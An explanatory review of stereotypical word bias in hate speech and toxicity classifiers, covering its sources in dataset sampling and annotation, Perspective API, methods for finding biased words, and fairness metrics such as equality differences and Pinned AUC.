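# Reducing word stereotypes in hate speech classifiers: finding them, measuring them, generalising the training text, and the cost in accuracy

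## How a hate speech classifier comes to stereotype words

A hate speech classifier is a program that scores or labels a piece of text for whether it is hateful. It learns from texts that people have already labelled, and it often learns to treat a particular word as hateful or harmless whatever the rest of the sentence means. Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, call this fault stereotypical bias. It often affects identity terms, which are words for social groups, such as "gay", "muslim" or "woman", but it can also affect first names and the names of sports.

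The best-known case comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions of their classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma found that changing only the name in a sentence could change the score. Their classifier gave "kat is a woman" 0.63, enough for the label "hateful", but gave "alice is a woman" 0.23. It gave "my house is dirty" 0.86.

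### What the programs look for

Most definitions of hate speech depend on whom the speech targets. Badjatiya and colleagues define it as speech that attacks people for their race, religion, sex, disability, sexual orientation or a similar attribute. Profanity alone does not qualify, since someone who swears on remembering a missed phone call attacks nobody. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) illustrates the difference with three tweets. One accuses immigrants of harming society without using an insult, another aims a slur at a Hispanic person, and the third uses slurs to tell a personal story. A program that looks for bad words would miss the first and wrongly flag the third.

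Toxicity is broader than hate speech. Dixon and colleagues count a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave the discussion. A rude comment about a stranger's cooking may be toxic, but it isn't hate speech. The distinction matters because researchers often use toxicity scores to look for hate speech, and several of the systems discussed here score toxicity.

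### How training works, and how it goes wrong

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, give a plain account of the procedure. They paid crowd workers to judge whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack, with at least ten workers per comment. Then they cut each comment into short runs of words or characters and trained simple models on the counts. In the simplest kind, logistic regression, every run has a numerical weight. The model adds up the weights of the runs it finds and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to shrink a quantity called the cross-entropy,

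$$H(y,\hat{y}) = -\sum_i y_i \log \hat{y}_i$$

where $y$ is the label that people gave and $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. If people called a comment an attack, a score of 0.2 costs the model 1.61 and a score of 0.9 costs it only 0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. If a word turns up more often in attacks than elsewhere, a higher weight on that word usually lowers the cost, and so training raises the weight.

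Dixon's group and Badjatiya's group both used convolutional neural networks, which process words in sequence and can in principle distinguish "I am a gay man" from an insult. Dixon and colleagues think their network failed to do this because the training text contained too few harmless uses of "gay". The network could ignore the context and still rarely make an error that training would correct.

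The classifier labels a text hateful if its score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

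Dixon's original classifier had a high ROC-AUC of 0.960 on ordinary Wikipedia comments, but that figure would barely change if the classifier misjudged every harmless comment containing "gay". The word appears in about 0.5% of comments, or perhaps 160 of the 31,866 in the test set. Researchers therefore also compute error rates separately for each group.

### Where the stereotypes come from

The problem starts with how rare abuse is. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Wulczyn and colleagues found attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. Labelling a random sample means paying people to read thousands of harmless posts, so dataset builders search for abuse instead, usually by keyword.

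The tweets collected for Waseem and Hovy's *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People* (2016) show how a first name can become evidence of hate. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms, including "MKR", for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants drew sexist tweets. At least one tweet in the collection addresses a competitor called Kat. After they removed common function words other than "not", "kat" was the fifth most frequent word in the tweets they had marked as sexist, ahead of "girls" and "female". Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma trained on other data and do not say where their own "kat" score came from, so it may have nothing to do with the cooking show.

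Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with abuse in the same collection, because many of its tweets argue about women commentating on football. The researchers trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but manual inspection found that at most 5% were abusive.

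They also deleted 25 such topic words and retrained the classifier. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of abuse that it catches, fell from 80.5 to 74.7 on the collection's own tweets. Part of its earlier score had therefore come from relying on the stereotype. This means that removing a stereotype can make a classifier look worse when the test set has the same skew.

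Bias can also link a word to harmless text. Wiegand and colleagues noticed that "gamergate", another of the 17 search terms, is associated with non-abusive tweets.

A few prolific authors can skew a dataset as badly as a few search terms. A single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning one person's vocabulary and favourite subjects.

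Group names bring a problem of their own, because people use some of them disproportionately in attacks. Dixon and colleagues found "gay" in 3% of toxic Wikipedia comments against 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in their test set are toxic. If the same share holds for the training text, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

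More than half the comments containing "gay" would then be toxic. The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual". On this data, a classifier that used only the presence of "gay" would be right more often than wrong if it labelled those comments toxic. Length probably makes the problem worse, because toxic comments tend to be short, Dixon's networks were sensitive to length, and "I am a gay man" is five words long.

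Annotators are another source of stereotypes. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, told their crowd workers to judge the whole tweet and its context, even if it contained an offensive word. Some workers seem to have skimmed anyway. For example, they labelled a tweet as hate speech although it objected to "redskins" as a racist name. The workers also tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive, and a classifier trained on their labels learns the same ranking.

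Careful annotators disagree as well. Waseem and Hovy labelled a complaint about horrible lemon tarts on the cooking show as sexist, and their outside reviewer did not. For the Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues report an agreement of 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of the field by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), attributes the bias towards words to these two earlier steps, sampling and annotation, which seems right.

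The same steps can lead a classifier to treat a dialect as a sign of hate speech. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and ran them on tweets by users whose language resembled either African-American or white American usage. The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson data labelled 4.9% of the first group's tweets and 1.9% of the second's as hate speech. The one trained on the Founta data labelled 17.8% and 8.0% as "abusive". Nobody had labelled these tweets for hate beforehand, so the figures show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong, and some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people use certain words. When the researchers compared only tweets that shared a keyword, the gap shrank in most cases but did not disappear.

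### Four datasets

Much of the research on word stereotypes rests on four collections.

| Dataset | Size | How its makers found abuse | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiDetox (Wulczyn and colleagues) | 115,737 Wikipedia comments in the original release | Two thirds come from around the moments when Wikipedia blocked a user for personal attacks | Some group names occur mostly in attacks |
| Davidson Twitter set (Davidson and colleagues) | 24,802 tweets | Every tweet contains a term from Hatebase, a public list of hate terms | Only 5% is hate speech, while 76% is "offensive" |
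| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | 17 search terms, plus a few prolific users | Narrow topics and very few abusive authors |
| Founta (Founta and colleagues) | 80,000 tweets; the released file is larger and has duplicates | 12.5% are tweets with a strongly negative tone and an offensive word | Swear words dominate the abuse, and the labels blur together |

The label "hateful" means different things in different experiments. Wulczyn and colleagues asked about personal attacks, and Dixon and colleagues used Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Badjatiya and colleagues call their Wikipedia labels "hateful" and "neutral", but their "hateful" very probably means "toxic", because their data is exactly the same size as Dixon's toxicity data (95,692 comments for training, 32,128 for development and 31,866 for testing).

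They merged the "hateful" and "offensive" classes in the Davidson tweets, so about four in five tweets counted as hateful. A classifier trained on such data can treat ordinary slang as a sign of hate, and theirs gave "i gotta go" a hate score of 0.71. Keeping the original three labels doesn't prevent this kind of error either. Davidson's 2017 classifier, which used them, misjudged a tweet in which a gay man welcomed an openly queer actor's leading role.

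The blurring in Founta arose during annotation. In trial rounds, the workers confused "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" so often that the researchers merged them into a single label. The workers were judging English tweets, and 48% of them came from Venezuela.

### Perspective API

For most of the past decade, the standard tool in this field was Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw that takes a text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It launched in 2017 and grew out of the work on Wikipedia comments. Jigsaw (2021) reported that it was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

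Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and asked why it spread. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and carried Google's name. Once popular benchmarks adopted it, researchers kept using it so that their results stayed comparable. Of the papers, 83 tested other classifiers against it and 50 used it to measure online discussion. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter the text that such models learn from, so its mistakes affected much more than comment sections.

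Jigsaw's Perspective model made similar mistakes. On 15 August 2018, Badjatiya and colleagues recorded toxicity scores of 0.83 for "those guys are nerds" and 0.87 for "that arab killed the plants". Those scores are out of date, because Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly without numbering the versions. When other researchers later rescored one benchmark, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective still over-flagged LGBTQ+ content, reclaimed slurs and African-American English, and missed hate that depends on background knowledge. Since Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, outsiders cannot tell which step introduced which bias.

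Jigsaw will switch off Perspective API after 31 December 2026 and will give no direct help with migration, according to the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to rerun old experiments on it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a partial record. They are critical of the replacements. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and according to its own documentation it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Newer models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy must supply the definitions.

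### Who bears the errors, and where to intervene

A false positive harms the person who wrote the text, who may belong to the group that the classifier is meant to protect. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that flagging a targeted minority's speech penalises the victim, while missing abuse leaves the perpetrator alone. In their 2017 study, the hateful tweets that the classifier labelled harmless tended to contain no slurs or curses. In one such tweet, the writer claimed that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States and called everyone else foreign filth.

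How much harm a bias does depends on how the operator uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues consider a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" too high. If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, people can hardly discuss being gay there. If moderators use the scores to choose which comments to review before publication, they review these comments first, so these comments appear sooner and other comments wait longer. If the site publishes comments in batches, the bias may do no harm to any commenter.

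The bias can be reduced by changing the data, the training or the output. Changing the output is the crudest approach. The operator can refuse to score any text that mentions a protected attribute, which prevents false positives on those texts but also lets through every attack that names the group. Changes to training include altering the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the classifier.

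One way to change the training data is to add harmless sentences that contain the word. Another is to rewrite the existing sentences, replacing "Indian" with a marker for nationality and "Ferrari" with a marker for a car. Badjatiya and colleagues chose rewriting. They argue that added sentences bring in other words and can skew those too, and that a change to the model may suit only one type of classifier. Rewriting requires a list of words to replace, which they call bias sensitive words. A program can compile this list.

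## Finding the words a classifier stereotypes

Badjatiya and colleagues call a word bias sensitive if a classifier is unreasonably biased towards it, and to a very high degree. A program can measure how strongly a classifier reacts to "idiot" or "sikh", but a person has to decide which reaction is unreasonable. They can do this at the start, by writing the list of words themselves, or at the end, by sorting the words a program has found.

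### Lists written by hand

Dixon and colleagues drew up their own list of 51 identity terms covering sexuality, gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, age and disability. In their data, "queer" is five times as common in toxic Wikipedia comments as in comments overall, "muslim" is twice as common, and "bisexual" is a third as common. However, the figure for "bisexual" is based on about one toxic comment, or 0.01% of the toxic comments.

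A hand-made list requires neither the training data nor the classifier, and it focuses on words whose misjudgement is likely to hurt somebody. But it covers only the groups its writers thought of. "Tamilian" is not on the list, and *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17. Words such as "black" and "white" also have uses unrelated to people. Dixon's group hoped later work would automate the search.

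Human labels can replace the list of 51 words, but labelling takes far more work than writing the list. Garg and colleagues describe a study that used Civil Comments, a large collection of comments from news sites in which annotators had marked mentions of 24 identities.

### Counting words in the training data

The first automatic method that Badjatiya and colleagues propose, skewed occurrence, requires the labelled training texts. It keeps words that occur more than a set number of times and appear in more hateful texts than neutral ones. It then ranks these words by how many texts contain them, using the hateful share only to break ties. A word in 500 texts, 260 of them hateful, would rank above a word in 499 texts that were all hateful.

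One of their examples is a Twitter account name, disguised as "@ABC", that occurs in 13 hateful and 4 neutral training tweets. Its hateful share of 76% passes the second test, and it passes the first if the frequency threshold is below 17. Badjatiya and colleagues conclude that their classifier associates the name with hate, and cite a harmless tweet mentioning it that scored 0.80.

This example is weaker evidence of a stereotype than it looks. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) reports that about 83% of the tweets in this dataset are either hate speech or offensive, and Badjatiya's group counted both as hateful. If a name had no connection to hate, then on average 14 of every 17 tweets containing it would be hateful. If anything, "@ABC" is slight evidence that a tweet is harmless. The score of 0.80 doesn't show that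 the classifier stereotypes the name either, since a program that ignored the text and always gave the average would answer 0.83, and Badjatiya's group don't give the tweet's score without the name.

The rule compares each word with an even split, but it should use the dataset's own average. Almost any common word passes on the Twitter data, while on Wikipedia, where toxic comments are rare, a word needs a much stronger link to abuse. "Gay" probably passes there, but "homosexual" and "muslim" fail.

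Local mutual information, which Mozafari and colleagues used, avoids this problem. For a word or phrase $w$ and a class $c$, such as "hateful", it is

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,c) = p(w,c)\,\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the overall share of the class, $p(c\mid w)$ is its share among occurrences of $w$, and $p(w,c)$ is the fraction of all words or phrases in the data that are occurrences of $w$ within the class. The logarithm is positive only if the class is more common around $w$ than overall. For "@ABC" it is $\log(0.76/0.83)$, or about −0.09, so the name would drop out. For "muslim" on Wikipedia it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the word would stay in.

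The factor in front gives common words higher scores, sometimes too much higher. With Dixon's figures, and counting comments instead of individual words, "gay" scores 0.0052, "white" 0.00022 and "muslim" 0.00013. "White" scores higher than "muslim" because people use it more, although it is only 1.3 times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall.

Mozafari and colleagues ranked two-word phrases in this way in the Davidson tweets and in an enlarged version of the Waseem and Hovy collection. The top phrases for racism included words such as "islam" and "muslims", and those for sexism included "women" and "feminism". The same associations mostly held in the test tweets, so a classifier that had learned them would score higher on those tweets. In the Davidson data, the top phrases for hate speech contained slurs, which the formula cannot distinguish from the name of a religion.

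### Scoring one word at a time

Counts describe the training data, and a classifier may not have learned everything in it. The second automatic method of Badjatiya and colleagues tests the classifier directly. A program submits a text that consists of a single word and records the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class other than "neutral":

$$\mathrm{SPCPD}(w) = \max_{c \neq \text{neutral}} p(c \mid w)$$

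SPCPD stands for "skewed predicted class probability distribution". If a classifier with two classes gives the one-word text "muslims" a 0.81 probability of being hateful, the word's SPCPD value is 0.81. A word is listed as stereotyped if its value reaches a threshold, usually close to 0.5. Anyone who can send text to a classifier and read the scores can do this without seeing the training data.

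Badjatiya and colleagues tried the method on Perspective by getting a toxicity score for each of the 400,000 words in GloVe, a public collection of word embeddings, and ranking them. Then they wrote sentences around high-scoring words. "Can you throw that garbage please" scored 0.74, and "People will die if they kill Obamacare" scored 0.78. These examples show that a high score for a word can point to a real error, but not how often it does, because the researchers printed only sentences that Perspective misjudged and tried none built around low-scoring words.

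A one-word text also differs from the whole comments the classifier learned from. Short comments on Wikipedia are more often toxic, so part of a high score may come from the text's length. Conversely, a word can score low alone but raise the score of a sentence. The single-word test could therefore miss "she" and "woman", which Badjatiya and colleagues count as bias sensitive if "Is Alex acting weird because she is a woman?" scores much higher than the same question about a man.

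The two automatic methods also cannot find words that a classifier wrongly treats as harmless, since one keeps only words with a hateful majority and the other ignores the neutral class. Both work on single words, so neither would list "middle eastern" or "african american", which are on the hand-made list. The researchers say that the methods can be extended to phrases with more computation, but they argue that a bias towards a word spreads to the phrases that contain it.

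### The words on the lists

Badjatiya and colleagues print the top-ranked words for both of their datasets.

| Data and method | Words, highest ranked first |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, skewed occurrence | get, youre, nerd, mom, yourself, kiss, basement, cant, donkey, urself, boi |
| Wikipedia, single-word scores | pissed, gotta, sexist, righteous, kitten, kidding, snake, wash, jew, dude |
| Twitter, skewed occurrence | lol, yo, my, ya, girl, wanna, gotta, dont, yall, yeah |
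| Twitter, single-word scores | feelin, clap, lovin, gimme, goodnight, callin, tryin, screamin, cryin, doin |

Only "jew" and "girl" clearly name a social group. Some of the other words are probably real evidence of abuse. Personal attacks address the reader, which would explain "youre", "yourself" and "urself". "Mom" and "basement" sound like the old taunt about grown men who live with their mothers. A classifier is partly right to react to these words, and hiding them may reduce its accuracy.

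The words in the Twitter lists look more like informal speech. Seven of the ten words in the last row are verbs with the final "g" dropped, and "yall", "gotta" and "wanna" are informal too. Davidson and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on these tweets flag African-American usage more often than white usage, and such spellings may be part of the reason. Many other Americans also write this way, so the list can't show which speakers the classifier penalises.

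The first word in the first row, "get", doesn't seem to fit the rule Badjatiya and colleagues describe. More than half of the Wikipedia comments containing this common verb would have to be toxic, but only about a tenth of the comments in the collection are. "Gay" is missing from the list, although it should meet the rule and is probably more common than "boi", which is included. The program that made the list may have differed from the published procedure.

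The single-word list for Wikipedia may also depend on the training run. Badjatiya and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs because the variance was high. Those averages imply that the uncorrected classifiers gave the listed words a mean score of about 0.39, which is below the usual threshold, and gave the words on the hand-made list a mean of 0.41. On Twitter, the words found by the single-word test averaged about 0.76, so that list seems much more stable.

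Badjatiya and colleagues nevertheless consider their automatic lists better than the manual one. They rely on Pinned Bias, a measure they compute from single-word scores, which they take to show that the classifier isn't biased towards the hand-picked terms. This comparison favours the single-word test, which chooses words by the same kind of score. Their own example sentences are also evidence against their conclusion. Before any correction, "he is a gay" scored 0.786 and "he hit the donkey" scored 0.289, although "donkey" is on an automatic list and "gay" is only on the manual one.

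To keep plain insults off the list, Badjatiya and colleagues suggest skipping any word in a standard dictionary of abusive words, so the classifier can go on treating it as a sign of hate. This makes sense for most slurs. But they give "that's just fucking great, man", which scored 0.80, as an example of bias, and a dictionary that contained the swear word would preserve the association that caused the error. A dictionary that contained "queer" would do the same for a word that many people use to describe themselves. Dictionaries also have gaps. "Pissed" is at the top of one of the lists, and a general English dictionary is unlikely to contain insults that people use in only one country.

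### Separating causes from correlations

Ghosh and colleagues looked for such local words and tried to separate words that raise a score from words that merely occur in high-scoring texts. They collected 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and used Perspective's scores to divide them into toxic and non-toxic. No human labelled the tweets, and the method requires no access to the training data.

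In the first step, they compared each word's odds of appearing in a country's toxic tweets with its odds of appearing in the rest. These ratios are unreliable for rare words, so they combined each count with a prior estimate of the word's frequency and allowed for variance. They then kept only words that were unusually common in one country's toxic tweets compared with a balanced sample from all seven countries, which removed swear words used everywhere. This left between 260 words (Jamaica) and 666 (India) per country.

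For the second step, Ghosh and colleagues wrote 33 sentences containing "person", such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and replaced "person" with each noun or name from the first step. The scores should rise if Perspective is reacting to the word itself, and hardly change if the word only tends to appear alongside toxic words. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) describes an earlier method that also swaps words in sentences but averages the changes in score. Ghosh and colleagues kept all 33 scores because a slur should raise the score of every sentence, while a harmless word should raise none.

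They classify the words by whether Perspective reacts to them and by whether people would want it to.

| | Perspective reacts to the word | The word only occurs in toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction is desirable | "bastard": the classifier works | "madarchod", a Hindi insult: the classifier misses it |
| A reaction is undesirable | "hindus": a stereotype | "indian": no fault |

These examples were chosen to explain the scheme. In the results for India, "indian" was in the same group as "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist", all of which raised the scores, so it seems to belong with the stereotypes. The classifier also missed some insults. For example, "Madarchod, let it go!" scored 0.10, while the English equivalent scored 0.97.

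A clustering program sorted the words into four groups by their pattern of scores. The insults in the first group pushed every sentence close to the top of the scale. The second group, which included "muslim" and "feminist", most affected sentences with middling scores. The third had a weaker effect and included local slurs such as "presstitute", an Indian insult for journalists. The words in the fourth group had almost no effect.

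The researchers then asked 25 people in each country to rate the words. Indian raters found the "muslim" group no more offensive than the words Perspective ignored, which supports calling Perspective's reaction to that group a stereotype. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Nigerian raters found the corresponding group, which included "feminist", "africans" and "maggot", slightly more offensive than the supposed local slurs. An outsider could easily have put those words in the wrong row of the table. Even the local raters may not represent their country, since the Indian ones probably over-represented the middle class and upper castes.

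Ghosh and colleagues also showed why counting words in the training data can miss a bias. They trained their own classifier on Civil Comments, starting from DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text. Then they deleted every training comment that contained any of 120 suspect words and trained the classifier again. It remained biased against those words. On a version of ROC-AUC that compares harmless texts containing a suspect word with toxic texts that lack it, its score worsened slightly, from 0.88 to 0.86. They think the bias came from the general text, in which case counting words in the labelled comments would not have revealed it.

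Replacing the words with a blank marker also gave an average of 0.86, but the effect differed between groups. The measure rose by 0.11 for the group of strong insults and fell by 0.04 for the group with words like "muslim". A correction that works for one kind of word can therefore fail for another, so it is worth sorting a list before using it.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model unlabelled comments from a sample of 5,000 in Civil Comments and asked it for surface patterns, each with a line of code that tests whether a text contains the pattern. The model suggested 1,695 patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava removed the faulty and duplicate ones, then used the labels to find patterns that were significantly associated with toxicity in one part of the sample and again in another, and kept the top ten.

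Next they tested whether classifiers used these patterns. GPT-4o rewrote comments to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checked the result. For the classifier built on BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, removing religious words lowered the toxicity probability by 43 percentage points on average, and removing words for sexual orientation lowered it by 49. These figures are upper limits, because when a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and left the others, nine of the ten patterns still had a significant effect.

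Six of the patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm in Mozafari's formula without the factor in front. The top ten were all insults and covered none of the eight groups. Ranking by strength of association puts the most reliable insults first, so a short list may contain no identity terms.

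The new method doesn't settle which patterns are unreasonable. Ravuru and Srivastava list derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" among the spurious patterns, and removing these words caused the largest drop, 67 points. But a comment without its insult is often no longer toxic, so the score should fall. When they ran the same test on film reviews, it flagged no sentiment words, which they explain are what the task measures. "Idiot" has much the same relation to toxicity, so someone still has to go through the ten patterns and remove the insults.

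Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o moderate harmless comments from three datasets. It wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive words, but comments without offensive words were far more numerous and made up about half of its false positives. A list of offensive words would miss that half, though a list of identity terms might catch some of it, because a comment about Muslims, for example, can be free of offensive words.

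Wang and colleagues asked three models to imagine who had written a short comment and in what situation. They used word lists for topics such as politics to measure whether the imagined scene was closer to a topic than the comment was. Then they compared comments the model wrongly flagged with harmless ones it passed. Debate, conspiracy and politics were more prominent in the scenes for the flagged comments. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its errors were more strongly linked to particular topics.

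An imagined scene may not reflect how a model reached its decision, and Wang and colleagues don't treat it as an explanation. They therefore put topic cues in front of harmless comments and found that the cues changed how often the models flagged those comments. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers can apply the method to newer ones because it uses only a model's output.

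## Measuring bias on labelled test sets

To measure how badly a classifier misjudges texts that contain suspect words, researchers usually group labelled texts by identity term and compare the classifier's errors between the groups. A list of suspect words alone doesn't provide this measurement.

### Comparing error rates

Dixon and colleagues proposed two sums. For a set $T$ of identity terms,

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |FPR - FPR_t|$$

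$$\text{False negative equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |FNR - FNR_t|$$

Here $FPR$ and $FNR$ are the false positive and false negative rates on the whole test set, and $FPR_t$ and $FNR_t$ are the rates on the texts that contain the term $t$. Both sums are zero if the classifier makes each kind of error equally often for every term.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmless and 100 hateful texts for each of three terms, and a classifier makes these errors:

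| Term | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| muslim | 15 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| canadian | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All three | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |

The false positive equality difference is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40, and the false negative equality difference is 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.20. "Canadian" adds 0.15 to the first sum even though the classifier rarely flags harmless texts that contain it. The sums measure only how uneven the errors are across terms, so they mean little without the overall error rates. If the classifier flagged 40% of the harmless texts for every term, the first sum would fall to zero. A classifier that flagged every text would get zero, the best possible score, on both.

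Equality differences grow with the number of terms, so they are hard to compare between papers. Dixon and colleagues report a false positive equality difference of 74.13 for their uncorrected classifier, but they used 51 terms, and each can add at most 1 to the sum. They trained each classifier ten times, so the figure probably adds up all ten runs. That would make it about 7.4 per run, or 0.15 per term in each run.

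Error rates also depend on the threshold. Dixon's group used the threshold at which the two error rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments. A website that wanted fewer wrongful deletions would set a higher threshold and might get quite different sums. A site that only ranks comments for review has no threshold.

### A test set made from templates

Ordinary comments contain too few examples of most identity terms for this kind of comparison. "Bisexual" occurs in 0.03% of the Wikipedia comments, which would be about ten comments in Dixon's test set. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates with a gap and filled it with each identity term. The resulting collection, known as Wiki Madlibs, has about 77,000 sentences, or roughly 1,500 per term, and half of the sentences are toxic.

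One harmless template is "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and one toxic template is "___ people are gross and universally terrible". Every term goes into the same templates, so any difference in scores between two terms must come from the terms themselves.

The set suits toxicity classifiers better than hate speech classifiers. In one toxic template, the speaker names their own identity and then tells the reader "I hate your guts". That is toxic but not hate speech, since it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a group. A hate speech classifier that correctly let it pass would be scored as having made a false negative.

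### Pinned AUC

ROC-AUC needs no threshold, but computing it separately for each term can hide a bias completely. Dixon and colleagues show this with an imaginary classifier that scores every comment containing "short" too high. The toxic "short" comments still mostly outscore the harmless ones, so the ROC-AUC for that group is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall" and for those containing "average". For all the comments combined, it drops to 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments outscore toxic comments from the other groups. But the combined score doesn't show which word is responsible.

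Dixon's group therefore mixed each group with a sample of everything else. If $D$ is the whole test set, $D_t$ the texts that contain the term $t$, and $s$ a function that draws a sample, then

$$\text{Pinned AUC}_t = \text{AUC}\big(s(D_t) + s(D)\big), \qquad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|$$

Half of the mixed set contains the term, and the other half represents the whole test set. In the example, Pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, so it correctly identifies "short".

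The Pinned AUC equality difference turns these values into a single number:

$$\sum_{t \in T} |\text{AUC} - \text{Pinned AUC}_t|$$

where AUC is the ROC-AUC on all the terms together. Dixon and colleagues and, later, Badjatiya and colleagues used this sum to judge their corrections. It can be misleading even in Dixon's own example. "Tall" and "average" each add 0.05, while "short" adds nothing, because its Pinned AUC happens to equal the overall figure of 0.79. The entire sum comes from the two words that the classifier treats properly, so anyone who wants to know which group is affected has to look at the separate values.

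### Why its authors lost confidence in it

In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn that Pinned AUC is reliable only if every group has the same proportion of toxic texts. All five of the original paper's authors co-wrote this warning. They imagined a group whose texts all score too high, which gave a Pinned AUC of 0.94. When they kept the scores the same but raised the proportion of toxic texts in the group, Pinned AUC rose and the classifier seemed less biased; lowering the proportion made Pinned AUC fall.

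This happens because ROC-AUC is computed over pairs of one toxic and one harmless text. In the mixed set, either text can come from the group or from the general sample, so there are four kinds of pair. Pinned AUC is the average of the ROC-AUCs for these four kinds, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. If a classifier stereotypes a word as toxic, the resulting errors are mainly in pairs of a harmless text from the group and a toxic text from the general sample. When half the texts in each part are toxic, these pairs make up 25% of the total. Removing half the group's harmless texts reduces their share to 17%, so the same errors lower pinned AUC by less.

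Borkan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Version 1 was the original, and Jigsaw had trained version 6 with corrections for bias. The researchers ran both on Wiki Madlibs and then on a skewed copy, from which they had randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay". This left 1,136 of the 1,514 "gay" sentences, two thirds of them toxic. They repeated the deletion 100 times and averaged the results.

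| Term | Version 1, even set | Version 1, skewed set | Version 6, even set | Version 6, skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The deletion raised version 1's value for "gay" from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier's scores for the remaining sentences did not change. It also reduced the apparent benefit of Jigsaw's corrections from 0.09 to 0.06. Someone who had only the skewed set would conclude that version 1 treated "gay" no worse than "lesbian".

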